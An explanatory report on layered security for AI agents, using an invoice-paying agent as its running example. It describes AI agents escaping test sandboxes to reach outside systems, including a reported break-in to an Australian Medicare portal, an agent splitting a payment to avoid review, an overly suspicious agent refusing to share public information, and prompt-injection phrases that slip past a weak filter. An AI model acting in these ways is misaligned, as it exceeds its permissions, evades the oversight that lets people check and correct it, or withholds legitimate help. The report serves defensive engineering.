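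The models' safeguards worked in some cases. Agents running on Claude models often recognised malicious requests, and one refused to write code that would have exposed credentials. Another agent became so suspicious that it would not explain how a session token was stored, although that information was public.

Kirk and Daly describe individual demonstrations and give no success rates, so their tests do not show how often a well-configured agent would leak a secret. The worst leak also came from an unusually permissive model. But the Gmail test shows that an agent may recognise a risk only after it has disclosed the secret. Kirk and Daly point out that agents can't expose secrets they were never given, so a broker that keeps secrets from the agent would remove the need to rely on its judgement.

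Researchers also saw an agent without a browser tool open the test website using a command-line program. A company that wants to keep an agent off the web therefore has to block the connection, not just remove the browser.

### Test environments that failed to contain agents

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI found that their agents had reached outside systems during cyber security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to systems belonging to three real organisations.

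The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open. The models could therefore reach the internet without breaking out of the environment. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. A single mistake was therefore enough to expose real systems.

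Anthropic now wants cyber security tests to run without internet access by default. The test environment should connect only to the model's own service, and the keys for that service should be stored outside the environment. Testers should verify this setup before every evaluation. In the prompt, they should tell the model not to use the internet, rather than tell it that it has no access. Anthropic thinks that falsely telling its models they had no access may have led them to question whether the systems they found were real.

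The OpenAI case shows why checking the configuration is not enough. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had tested and validated its sandbox, which gave the agents no direct internet access. But the agents could reach an internal service that supplied software packages and could itself reach the internet. They exploited previously unknown flaws in that service and eventually got into Hugging Face's systems.

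OpenAI's technical report describes several changes:

- High-risk code must run in sandboxes based on virtual machines.
- Two independent layers restrict the network, one at the sandbox and one across the wider computing cluster.
- Technical controls prevent a program from changing its own network limits.
- OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that its sandboxes can still reach.

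This design would still offer some protection if one layer failed, although OpenAI's description is not independent evidence that the new layers work.

Both companies were testing hacking skills with some of their usual safeguards switched off, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often an invoice agent would try to leave its sandbox. In a later OpenAI evaluation, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than 100-fold when they ran with the production harness and system prompt. The lessons about containment still apply to ordinary agents, because they can also have an open connection or a vulnerable service within reach.

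The manufacturer's purchase-order server could be such a service. It has to be on the invoice agent's allow-list, and it may also download suppliers' catalogues from the internet. If the agent or a malicious script took over the server, either could send data out through the server's internet connection. The manufacturer should therefore check what each permitted server can reach, and could move the catalogue downloads to a separate machine that the agent cannot contact.

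## Human approval, monitoring and shutdown

Some of the invoice agent's proposals, such as the €12,000 payment for PO-2214, need a person's approval because no rule can decide them. If that person makes a mistake, or the agent gets around the approval requirement, someone has to notice, stop the agent and repair the damage.

### Which actions need a person

An action should require human approval if nobody can undo it, if a mistake would be expensive, or if it commits the company to something new. Requiring approval above a set amount would catch only some of these actions. It would miss the renewal of a low-priced document-signing subscription, or a change to a supplier's bank account number, which costs nothing that day but redirects every later payment meant for that supplier.

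OpenAI recommends setting an enforced limit, a required approval and a recovery path for each kind of consequential action, including production changes, movements of sensitive data and large payments. The approver also needs authority for that kind of action. The clerk may pay up to €50,000, so she can approve PO-2214. If she isn't authorized to sign contracts, the renewal has to go to someone who is. Otherwise, the agent could gain authority by asking the wrong person.

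### What an approval should cover

OpenAI wants reviewers to see the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination. A clerk who sees only a request to use the payment tool has nothing to check. The approval screen should also show where each value came from. If it shows that the amount came from the purchase-order system but the account number came from an email that arrived this morning, the clerk knows to phone the supplier.

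Ordinary software should build the approval screen from the tool call. If the model writes the summary, a planted instruction could make it describe a fraudulent payment as routine.

The approval should cover only that payment. To ensure this, the enforcement point can compute a hash of the tool's name, all the parameters, an expiry time and a random number. The clerk's device signs the hash with a private key that the agent cannot reach. When the agent makes the call, the enforcement point computes the hash again, checks the signature and marks the approval as used. Changing one digit of the account number changes the hash, so the call fails. If the call contains only a batch identifier, the hash has to include the batch's contents, or the agent could add payments after the clerk signs.

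A signed statement of this kind is called a mandate. The Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced in September 2025, uses mandates for purchases by shopping agents. If the customer is present, the merchant fixes the cart's contents and price, and the customer signs that exact cart. If the agent will buy something later, such as concert tickets when they go on sale, the customer signs an intent mandate that states what the agent may buy and within what limits. Others can check these signatures without trusting the agent.

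An intent mandate leaves more to the agent's judgement, because any purchase within its limits will look authorised. A signature also does not prove that the customer read the screen before signing.

### Consent fatigue and plans

Human approval becomes less useful when agents ask for it too often. In its August 2026 post, NIST warned that heavy reliance on human approval creates "a severe risk of consent fatigue". It compared the problem to MFA bombing, in which an attacker sends a victim repeated login notifications until the victim approves one. Users who are constantly asked for permission learn to click "allow" just to keep the work moving, so the approvals in the log no longer show that anyone made a decision.

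NIST bases this warning on the comparison and gives no approval rates for agents. A high approval rate would be hard to interpret anyway. If 99 of 100 requests are legitimate, a careful reviewer approves 99 and a reviewer who reads nothing approves all 100. The share of harmful requests that reviewers refuse would be more informative.

The problem may be even worse than with login notifications. A victim who was not logging in has reason to suspect a notification, but the clerk asked the agent to pay invoices and expects its questions.

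An agent's questions can also put the user at risk. MCP's elicitation feature lets an agent ask the user for more information during a task. NIST warns that an agent could use it to request the user's password and then impersonate them. The MCP specification warns against using elicitation for sensitive information.

A company can reduce the number of approval requests by having people approve a plan in advance. NIST mentions "flight plans" that AI providers are developing for this purpose. For Monday's run, the clerk might approve a plan to pay PO-2209 to the registered account if the invoice matches, and to report any problem to her. She makes one decision before the agent reads any emails, so no supplier can have influenced the plan.

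The plan protects the clerk only if software turns it into rules and refuses any action they don't allow, because a plan that exists only as text in the model's context is just another instruction. The plan can't include facts that nobody knows yet, such as the damage to the brackets, and a vague plan like "resolve all supplier issues" authorises almost anything. Approving each step avoids these problems because the clerk sees the actual values, but she may see dozens of requests and lose track of what they add up to. For example, each of two €6,000 payments for PO-2214 might look fine to her on its own.

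For work like the invoice run, it seems best for the clerk to approve a narrow plan for the routine payments, and for the enforcement point to request her approval again only when the agent proposes something outside that plan. She then gets few enough requests to read each one.

### A record of each action

To investigate a payment later, the company needs to connect it to the person who started the task. OpenAI's minimum list for agent logs includes the initiating person, the agent, the task, the tool action, the policy decision and the effect. For the payment to the bracket supplier, the record might look like this:

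```
{
  "time": "Monday 09:32:14",
  "initiator": "clerk-17",
  "agent": "invoice-agent/instance-7f3",
  "task": "monday-run-88",
  "grant": "token-5521",
  "tool_call": {
    "tool": "submit_payment",
    "purchase_order": "PO-2209",
    "account": "supplier-register/88",
    "amount_cents": 820000
  },
  "policy_decision": "allowed, payment rule version 14",
  "approval": "plan-88, signed by clerk-17",
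  "effect": "settled, bank reference 90417",
  "previous_hash": "c41e..."
}
```

The `grant` field identifies the token but doesn't contain it, because otherwise anyone who could read the log might use the token. The policy's version number matters because the finance department may have changed the rule by the time someone investigates.

The enforcement point should write the first part of the record before it forwards the call and add the effect once the payment system replies. If it wrote the whole record at the end, a crash before then could leave a payment with no record. Separating the two parts also lets investigators distinguish an attempt the policy blocked from a payment that went through.

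Sources disagree about how much text to keep. Help Net Security reports that the guidance by Rittenhouse and Johnson recommends sending every prompt, tool call and response to storage that nobody can alter. OpenAI prefers to keep references and decision data, and as little as possible of the content, which may be private. Full text is more useful after a prompt injection, because investigators need to find the planted instruction. NIST's May 2026 workshop on AI incidents gave another reason to keep it. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, AI systems may produce different outputs under similar conditions, so investigators may be unable to reproduce what happened. The manufacturer could keep the decision records for years and the full text for a shorter period, with the text encrypted and accessible only to investigators.

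### Hash-chained logs and independent evidence

An intruder who pays himself will want to change the log afterwards. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. Each record $r_i$ gets a hash that also depends on the hash of the record before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, r_i),$$

where $H$ is a cryptographic hash function and $\|$ joins the two pieces of data. If someone changes the amount in record 5, $h_5$ no longer matches, and neither does any later hash.

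An intruder who controls the whole log can recompute all the hashes from record 5 onwards, so the company has to copy the latest hash regularly to a place the intruder cannot reach, such as another company's server. If it does this every ten minutes, the intruder can still rewrite or delete records from the last ten minutes, but nothing older. The chain also does not show that a record was true when the software wrote it.

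The company should compare the agent's records with those of the system that received the request, because the agent's account is the weakest evidence. A model may report that it paid an invoice when the call failed, and a script that takes over the harness can write anything in the agent's records. The payment system records what it did, and an intruder who controls only the agent cannot change that record.

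The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) makes a similar distinction for AI tools that help detect and investigate attacks. Its August 2026 logging architecture treats their output as derived data, not an authoritative record of events, according to Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (2026).

The payment system records which token arrived, but if a thief used a valid bearer token, the entry looks just like one for the real agent. The system also doesn't record what the agent had read, so investigators need the harness log for that, even though it is less reliable.

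### The Medicare portal

Records help only if someone looks at them in time. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent that had been researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers the public health insurance scheme Medicare. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened next. Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* adds the date the breach was reported to the country's cyber security centre.

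| Date in 2026, Australian time | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia reports it to the Australian Cyber Security Centre | 88 |

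The widely reported figure of 84 days counts from 18 June, the date in the United States, to the email.

Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI documented the breach, and no alarm prompted the discovery. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found the breach in a review it began after the July attack on Hugging Face. The review covered billions of agent runs, so the delay is understandable, but without the July attack the breach might have gone unnoticed for longer. At least another 29 days passed between OpenAI's internal record and its email, and better detection would not have shortened that second delay.

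The email went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. This added about a day and a half, a short time compared with the rest of the delay. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform the government. He also said its chief executive, Sam Altman, had acknowledged that the company's protocols were not good enough.

The harm seems to have been small. OpenAI's email said the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, and had created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or credentials. This was OpenAI's account of its own agent, however, and the government ordered a separate forensic investigation.

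Such an investigation needs logs from the time of the breach. If the manufacturer deleted its payment logs after 60 days, a warning that arrived after 83 days would be of little use. Under the US federal baseline, logs stay searchable for six months and retrievable for a year, which would have been long enough.

A simple monitoring rule might have caught the agent much earlier. Albanese said the portal had repeatedly blocked the agent before it found a way in. Several refusals followed by a success are suspicious whatever the agent's task, so a rule can flag this pattern without any data on normal behaviour. More sophisticated detection needs that data, and Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend collecting at least 30 days of it before tuning detection rules, starting with the agents that pose the highest risk. Help Net Security points out that those agents keep running during that period.

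### An emergency stop

Suppose a company's finance department sees that its invoice agent is paying forged invoices. The company needs to stop the agent and also revoke its authority, because a token the agent has passed to another service may still work after the agent stops, and revoking the token does not stop a payment already in progress. OpenAI therefore treats stopping an agent and revoking its authority as separate operations.

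| Step | What it stops | What can outlive it |
|---|---|---|
| Halt new credentials | The authorization server and the credential broker issue nothing more to this agent | Tokens the agent already holds, and any keys or accounts it has created |
| End sessions | The running agent and its logins | Queued payments, scheduled jobs and other copies of the agent |
| Revoke tokens at the services that accept them | Further calls with those tokens | Tokens at services that check only the signature and expiry time |
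| Block egress | New connections from the agent's environment | Data that has already left, and connections that a permitted server makes itself |
| Stop sub-agents | Work that the agent has delegated | Agents at other companies, and instructions saved in shared memory |
| Reverse effects | Further harm from payments and changed records | Disclosed data, and money the recipient has already moved |

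The order helps the company check that nothing is missing, but the company should not wait for one step to finish before starting the next. Rittenhouse and Johnson want containment to act on credentials, network access, tools and data at the same time. Disabling the payment tool for this agent at the enforcement point may be the fastest way to stop the invoice fraud, because it takes effect even while a token is still valid.

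Participants in NIST's workshop pointed out that isolating one machine may not be enough, because an agent can act through many connected services. The authorization server's record of delegated tokens shows which sub-agents to stop. The manufacturer may have to phone another company to stop an agent there, so it should keep the contact number on hand.

The shutdown mechanism must also work without the agent's cooperation. A shutdown command that the harness has to carry out is useless if an intruder controls the harness. If the only shutdown mechanism runs on a rented server, the cloud operator can disable it.

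Workshop participants warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Rittenhouse and Johnson therefore recommend circuit breakers, which suspend an agent as soon as it crosses a threshold. OpenAI is more cautious and would automate only containment measures that people have approved in advance, leaving material or ambiguous incidents to human judgement. A company can follow both recommendations by letting software suspend the agent and requiring a person to restart it.

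An attacker could trigger an automatic stop to disrupt the company. A few hours' delay is usually harmless for invoices, but an agent that manages a hospital's power supply should probably fall back to a safe mode instead of stopping completely.

### Repair and restart

The finance department now has to find out which payments were fraudulent and ask the bank to recall them. If the stop interrupted a batch, the department should compare the agent's log with the payment system's before it pays anything again, or it may pay some invoices twice. Changed supplier records are easy to restore if the log contains the old values.

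Responders should copy the agent's environment before deleting it, since it may contain the malicious script. They also have to check the agent's saved notes, because a freshly installed agent would load any false account number planted there.

The most detailed official advice on restarting an agent after an incident is in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises that advice. Operators should rebuild the agent from verified copies of the weights, harness code and tool settings, and fix or report the weaknesses it exploited. Before restarting, they should check that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work, and that the new controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying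 what the agent did. Someone should also document the decision to restart and the remaining risk.

If the incident happened during training, a careless response could also reinforce the behaviour that caused it or teach the model to hide that behaviour better. The agencies ask developers to design recovery procedures that avoid both.

### The October 2026 practices

The document groups ten voluntary practices into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. NIST, NSA and CISA wrote it mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but say it may also apply to companies that deploy such agents.

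It covers what the agencies call an "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Examples include unauthorised financial transactions. If the invoice agent split the €12,000 payment to avoid review, that could qualify. The agencies also define near-misses, which could have led to such an incident but did not.

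Actions that result from prompt injection do not count as uninstructed, because an adversary gave the instruction. A payment caused by hidden text in an invoice would therefore be an ordinary cyber security incident. This distinction is useful to developers who want to learn how their models behave without interference. It is less helpful during an incident, when the finance department can't yet know why the agent is making the payments, and the emergency stop is the same whether or not an adversary instructed them.

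Much of the advice on preparation matches controls covered earlier, such as minimal access, strict network allow-lists and single-use environments. The agencies tell operators to expect that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". They also want operators to run drills, build ways to block or terminate an agent quickly, and set up channels for affected outsiders to report incidents.

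Operators should place canaries, decoys that reveal when an agent has exceeded its intended limits. They should also keep monitors and logs out of the agent's reach and assume that the model's output may contain attacks on the monitor. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that shutdown policies should also cover monitor failures, so that an agent does not keep running unobserved.

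The practices on reporting are directly relevant to the Medicare case. Under them, operators should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, even if those systems were not its final target, and share timelines and transcripts with their responders. The National Law Review's summary mentions no deadline for this notice beyond those in existing law. If the practices add none, a company could follow them and still take a month to email those affected.

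Ariel Parnes, of the security vendor Mitiga, complained in TechRadar that the monitoring advice omits identity logs. The law firm's summary supports this complaint, because it lists no layers to monitor beyond the four he named.

The agencies do list credential management among the established practices that operators should already follow, and they recommend limiting agents' access to what the task requires. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes that the agencies also refer to a separate report on protecting identity tokens. After an incident, they advise responders to revoke any credentials the agent accessed. Responders can do that only if they know which credentials those were, so in practice they need the logs that Parnes says are missing from the list.

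## How the layers fit together

The controls on the invoice agent form seven layers, from the hardware it runs on to the people who supervise it. The table lists them from the bottom up.

| Layer | Question | What has to be true for it to work | Adversary it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected execution | Is the approved code running where the host cannot read or change it? | The chips are sound, nobody tampers with the server, and the approved code is safe | Infrastructure operator; to some extent a co-tenant |
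| Identity | Which agent is calling, and for whom? | Private keys stay private, and the register of agents is accurate | A thief with a copied token; an impostor |
| Delegated authority | What may this agent do for this user in this task? | Software can turn the task into limits | A user or agent that wants rights it lacks |
| Tool-call checks | Is this call allowed with these values? | No call can bypass the check, and the data behind the rules is correct | Anyone who gets the agent to propose a forbidden call |
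| Control of untrusted content | Could a stranger's text have caused this call? | Every source has the right label | An outsider who controls content |
| Runtime confinement | What can the agent's code reach? | Neither the sandbox nor the servers it can contact have usable flaws | A compromised agent, tool or script |
| Oversight | Should a person allow this, and can the company stop and repair it? | Reviewers pay attention, and attackers cannot alter the logs | Any adversary whose actions people notice in time |

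Hardware is the bottom layer because the software layers depend on it. The dependence is one-way, since a TEE will protect even an agent that has no policy.

### Two attacks traced through the layers

Suppose the manufacturer rents a server for the harness, the enforcement point and the credential broker, but keeps the payment system and the supplier register in its own building. In one attack, a fraudster emails an invoice with a hidden instruction to change the bracket supplier's account number in the register. In another, an administrator at the cloud company copies the rented server's memory.

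| Layer | Hidden instruction in an invoice | Operator reads memory |
|---|---|---|
| Protected execution | Irrelevant, because the approved code is running | Stops the attack, unless the operator can break the hardware |
| Identity | Irrelevant, because the genuine agent makes the call | Makes a stolen token useless if its key is stored elsewhere |
| Delegated authority | Stops the edit, because the agent's token doesn't permit it | Limits what a stolen token can do |
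| Tool-call checks | Stop the edit, because no rule allows it | Irrelevant to the reading, which involves no tool call |
| Control of untrusted content | Stops the edit if the agent fixed its plan before reading | Irrelevant |
| Runtime confinement | Stops a script that tries to contact the register directly | Irrelevant, because it protects the host from the agent |
| Oversight | Can require approval and raise an alarm | Notices nothing until someone uses the stolen data |

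In the invoice attack, the control on untrusted content acts first, because the agent makes its plan before reading the invoice and that plan has no step that edits the supplier register. Without such a plan, the agent may well propose the edit, and the enforcement point will block it. An invoice agent has no reason to edit supplier records, so even one blocked attempt should raise an alarm.

Much of this protection, however, depends on the decision not to let the agent update the supplier register. Suppliers change banks, so someone will eventually suggest giving the agent that right. If the finance department grants it and writes a rule for it, both the token and the tool-call check will let the fraudster's edit through. The only remaining protections will be the label on the account number and the clerk's phone call to the supplier.

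In the memory attack, by contrast, the agent does nothing unusual. Without a TEE, the administrator's copy of memory contains invoices, saved notes, the system prompt and whatever tokens and keys the broker held, and the agent's log has no entry for the theft.

Binding a token to a private key doesn't help if an attacker can read both from the same memory. *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit* (Saboo and Dong, 2026) describes a refund agent whose signing key never leaves a hardware security module, a separate device that stores keys. The cloud administrator could not copy such a key, but might find the credentials the agent uses to request signatures from the device.

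An attacker who steals a token from Monday's run, along with its key, can use it only until 9:35, and only to pay registered accounts for two purchase orders. The leak of the suppliers' bank details and prices, however, can't be undone.

An operator who can change the rented server's memory, and not just read it, could also disable the broker, the policy check, the content labels or the agent's log, because they all run on that server. Only the controls on other machines would still work, such as the payment system's rules and the key on the clerk's own device.

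### Why the layers must fail independently

Suppose three layers each miss 10% of attacks. The share that gets past all three is

$$P(F_1 \cap F_2 \cap F_3) = P(F_1)\,P(F_2 \mid F_1)\,P(F_3 \mid F_1 \cap F_2),$$

where $F_i$ means that layer $i$ fails. If the failures are independent, this is $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1$, or 0.1%. If the second and third layers fail half the time once the first has, it is $0.1 \times 0.5 \times 0.5$, or 2.5%, which is 25 times as many successful attacks.

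Testing each layer separately would not reveal whether they tend to miss the same attacks. If each layer misses 10% of attacks overall, the second could still miss half of those that get past the first, as long as it misses only about 5.6% of the rest.

Adding layers may not help much if one administrator account can switch them all off. Suppose three layers each miss 10% of attacks and fail independently, but there is a 1% chance that an attacker controls an account that can disable all three. About 1.1% of attacks then succeed. A fourth layer with the same miss rate lowers that to only about 1.01% if it is under the same account, but to 0.11% if it is under a separate one.

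These numbers are illustrative, and none of the guides compared below reports how often its layers fail together. The calculation also assumes attacks are random, but real attackers look for gaps. Chu expects a rational attacker to target whichever layer has no control.

**A shared model** is one common reason that layers fail together. A company might use the same model to plan, to extract figures from emails, to screen those emails for planted instructions and to review proposed actions. Text that fools one copy has a good chance of fooling the others. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends having a second agent validate new tasks, having redundant agents check each other's outputs, and requiring several agents to approve actions with moderate stakes. These checks may add little if all the agents run on one model. Chu suggests mixing model families to protect groups of agents, which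 should help, but models from different developers can still share weaknesses. Pairing a model with a rule in ordinary code is better than pairing it with another model, because the rule fails for different reasons.

A shared administrator causes the kind of failure in the calculation above. If one login can edit the policy, the broker's rules and the logs, a single stolen password defeats all three. To prevent this, the finance department could control the payment limits and the IT department could control the sandbox, with the logs in an account that neither can edit alone.

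**Shared configuration and data** are easier to miss. For example, four checks rely on the supplier register. The enforcement point and the payment system both compare each payment's account with the register, the content labels treat it as trusted, and the approval screen shows the clerk that the account came from it. If the fraudster's edit to the register succeeds, a later payment to the changed account will pass all four checks. The company could have the payment system hold the first payment to any changed account until someone has phoned the supplier.

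One of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios shows how several weaknesses can combine. A customer support agent checks its permissions only when it starts, and it includes a scheduling component that nobody reviewed properly. An attacker who compromises the component can use the old permissions to reach account-management functions. The support agent is also poorly separated from the agents that handle billing and refunds, so the attacker then moves on to them.

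Layers can also cover different threats without backing each other up. Saboo and Dong's refund agent has three layers. It signs every database write, runs generated code in a sandbox without network access, and passes its inputs and outputs through a gateway with fixed rules. They test it with a customer who demands $10,000 for a $149 order. The signature doesn't stop this, because a tricked agent will sign the larger refund. The sandbox affects only generated code, which leaves the gateway as the sole check on the refund amount.

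The gateway code in their post is also weak. Its list of suspicious phrases includes "ignore previous instructions", but their example attack begins "Ignore all previous instructions", which doesn't match because of the extra word "all". A later rule blocks any update to the orders table that doesn't contain the text "149.00". That stops a plain $10,000 refund, but not a $9,000 refund in an update that also mentions the original price. This is demonstration code, and a real system would compare the numbers. But a buyer who is told that a system has three layers should ask how many of them act on the attack that matters most.

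In a related theorem, Chu states that a control that reads only one layer's data cannot detect an attack confined to another layer. The result follows almost directly from the assumption that the layers share no data. Chu also notes that dangerous attacks frequently cross several layers, where the theorem doesn't apply. The theorem is still a useful warning against expecting a strong control in one layer to make up for a missing one in another.

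### How published architectures divide the problem

Companies and governments have published several security architectures for AI agents, which differ even in their number of layers. Google alone has at least three versions. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) uses two layers, Saboo and Dong use three, and a Google Cloud demonstration uses five. How each architecture divides the problem matters more than the number of layers, because the division affects what the architecture leaves out.

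OpenAI sorts controls by where they sit, from the model to the affected resource, which makes it fairly easy to find the system that should enforce a given limit. It warns that no single layer can determine whether an action is safe. Microsoft's *Designing Secure Autonomous AI Agents with Defense in Depth* describes four layers: the model, the safety system around it, the application, and how the application presents itself to users. Microsoft considers the application layer decisive because it is the only one the companies building agents fully control.

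Díaz and colleagues combine a layer of fixed rules with a layer of models, because fixed rules lack context and models can't give guarantees. The rules are enforced outside the agent's model and might block any purchase over $500 and ask the user about those between $100 and $500. The second layer uses models to recognise attacks and risky plans. The rules may also consider earlier actions, for instance by requiring approval for outgoing mail after the agent has read suspicious data. That suits an assistant that rarely reads such data. The invoice agent reads strangers' emails on every run, so a rule that covered all untrusted data would always require approval.

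It isn't clear how much of this approach Google's products already use. Díaz and colleagues write that Google uses it, but Díaz and Olive (2025) call it an "aspirational framework" in *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents*, a summary of the work.

The six agencies' joint guidance, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, covers agents from design to operation. It is the broadest of these documents and works well as a checklist, but it gives little help in deciding which of its many recommendations to adopt first.

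*Securing Agentic AI Systems* (Arora and Hastings, 2025) proposes seven layers, beginning with infrastructure, which includes secure hardware. The paper evaluates this framework by assigning a layer to each of 12 tactics in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, but this doesn't show that the controls work.

| Source | Divides the problem by | Main omission |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Where a control sits | TEEs and attestation |
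| Microsoft | Part of the product | Hardware, sandboxing and network limits |
| Díaz and colleagues | Fixed rules or a model's judgement | Hardware and network limits |
| Australian Signals Directorate | Stage in the agent's life | Protection of memory from the host; attestation gets one line |
| Chu | Component and time until harm | Physical security of hardware; TEEs appear only as future work |
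| Arora and Hastings | Area of security work | Tests of the controls |

The three company guides and the joint guidance all leave out protection from the infrastructure operator. A company that hosts agents has little reason to present itself as the adversary, but the government agencies behind the joint guidance do not have that conflict of interest and left it out too. A company that relies only on these guides could defend well against the invoice attack and still have no defence against the memory attack.

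More importantly, they agree that a model should not be the only safeguard against serious harm. Microsoft wants code to determine when a person must review an action, because a model manipulated by an attacker may also decide that no review is necessary. The Australian Signals Directorate likewise wants designers or operators to make that decision.

The sources differ most on which tasks agents should do at all. The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. On a strict reading, the manufacturer should not have an invoice agent. But the agencies also recommend human approval for high-stakes actions, so they seem to expect some organisations to go further. OpenAI uses an invoice agent as an example, and Díaz and colleagues set rules for purchases. These companies sell agents or the models behind them, which may make them more willing to accept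 the risk. The agencies' caution seems right for a company that can't yet enforce limits in its payment system.

Chu's framework shows most clearly what is missing from the research. It is a table whose rows are seven parts of an agent system: the model, planning, memory, tools, coordination with other agents, the supply chain and governance. Its four columns show when an attack causes harm: immediately, later in the same session, in a future session, or after a delay with no fixed limit, as with a backdoor in the model's weights. Chu found no claimed defence in 7 of the 28 cells. One of the seven covers supply-chain attacks that cause harm in a future session, such as a tampered tool that plants a false note for the agent to use next month.

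Chu reports documented attacks in three of the seven undefended cells. This count looks too low, because the survey also places six papers in a fourth cell, which covers attacks hidden in a model's weights, and at least one of those papers demonstrates such an attack. The other 21 cells may also be unsafe, because Chu counted a cell as covered if anyone had published a defence claimed to apply to it, even if the claim was untested. For attacks that arrive through a tool and cause harm in a later session, the only claimed defence is human review. Chu didn't search for unpublished defences that companies may use.

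### What to adopt first

The manufacturer should first ask whether it needs an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests considering simpler solutions, including eliminating the task. OpenAI points out that conventional software can process invoices that match fixed rules and stop when one doesn't. If most suppliers send invoices in a standard format, the manufacturer could process those with conventional software and use the agent only for the rest. A fraudster's hidden instructions would then reach a model less often.

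A few controls are enough to start with for a low-risk agent that only reads data. For example, an agent that answers clerks' questions about delivery dates needs its own identity and read-only access to records that the clerk may already open. Setting this up takes some administrative work and adds little delay.

The company should then close the routes by which data could leave. The agent gets no mail tool and no open internet access, so it can't look up a carrier's website or send the answer to a customer. Data can also leak through the chat window. Díaz and colleagues warn that an answer can contain an image whose web address includes private data, which is sent out when the application loads the image. The company should block outside images, which takes almost no effort. It also needs basic logs and a way to switch the agent off.

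This agent doesn't need approval requests or content labels yet, because it has no consequential actions to block. It doesn't need a TEE yet either, unless another company hosts it and the delivery data is sensitive. If somebody later adds a mail tool, the agent will no longer be low-risk and will need a new review.

An agent that can move money needs more protection. The measures below are ordered to limit the worst outcome first and leave the most expensive changes until later. The figures come from the tests described earlier and may not match the manufacturer's own costs.

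| Step | Delay | Labour | Lost function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limits in the payment system on accounts and on the total for each order | Very little | Finance staff write and maintain the rules | Payments to new suppliers wait for a person |
| 2. Own identity, short-lived task tokens and a credential broker | A few extra requests | Staff register the agent and connect it to the login system | The agent can't use systems that accept only shared passwords |
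| 3. Human approval and a tested shutdown | Minutes or hours for each payment that waits | Clerks review payments, and staff run drills | The agent can't finish those payments alone |
| 4. Default-deny checks on every tool call | Small | Staff write rules for each tool and handle exceptions | Legitimate but unforeseen actions fail |
| 5. A sandbox and a short list of network destinations | About 7% longer in the Airlock tests | Staff maintain the list | Scripts that need other sites fail |
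| 6. Separation of untrusted content from decisions | Extra model calls | Developers redesign the agent | FIDES completed 50% of test tasks, against 84% without a defence |
| 7. A TEE, if another company runs the server | Model throughput falls by between less than 1% and 39% | Staff manage attestation and keys | Operators get fewer diagnostic tools |

The agent can start work before all seven steps are complete. With the first three in place, it could prepare payments for a clerk to release. The payment system must require the clerk's release, or the agent could pay without it. The company should complete steps 4 to 6 before it allows any payment without review. The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends increasing an agent's access and autonomy in stages, and reducing them again after failures.

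The clerk spends less time on checks as she reviews fewer payments. Suppose the agent handles 300 invoices a week and a careful check takes three minutes. Reviewing all of them takes 15 hours. If the company later trusts the agent with routine payments and sends her only 15 unusual ones, she spends 45 minutes. The sandbox may add some work. Saboo and Dong's version stops any script after five seconds or if it needs more than 64 megabytes of memory, so the clerk could have to process a large spreadsheet herself.

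Step 7 should come first if an outside company will hold a payment credential that doesn't expire quickly.

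## How to test whether the architecture works

A company can complete all seven steps and still be wrong about what they achieve. Someone may have mistyped a limit, or the payment system may still accept tokens that the finance department revoked an hour ago. Tests can find such mistakes if they measure the right thing.

A tester can email the agent an invoice for PO-2209 that contains a hidden instruction to pay a new account, then record whether the model proposed the payment, whether a control refused it, and whether any money left the company. These results can differ. If the model proposes the payment and the enforcement point refuses it, the model has failed but the company has lost nothing. If the enforcement point refuses a €12,000 payment and the agent then sends two payments of €6,000, the company has lost the money even though a control refused the original payment.

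Only the record of payments shows whether the architecture works, because its layers are meant to prevent losses even when an attacker fools the model. Testers should take that record from the payment system, since the agent's own log may be wrong. OpenAI also distinguishes between an action that an agent attempts and one that takes effect. In its example, a coding agent reads a planted instruction to install unapproved software and disable a security test. The agent may propose the change, but the repository's rules keep it out of production.

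The other two records help explain a good result. If the model resists every attack in a test, no money leaves, but the company has learned nothing about its controls. WASP, a benchmark for web agents, similarly distinguishes attackers who make partial progress from those who achieve their goal, according to *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026).

### Measuring reach before any attack

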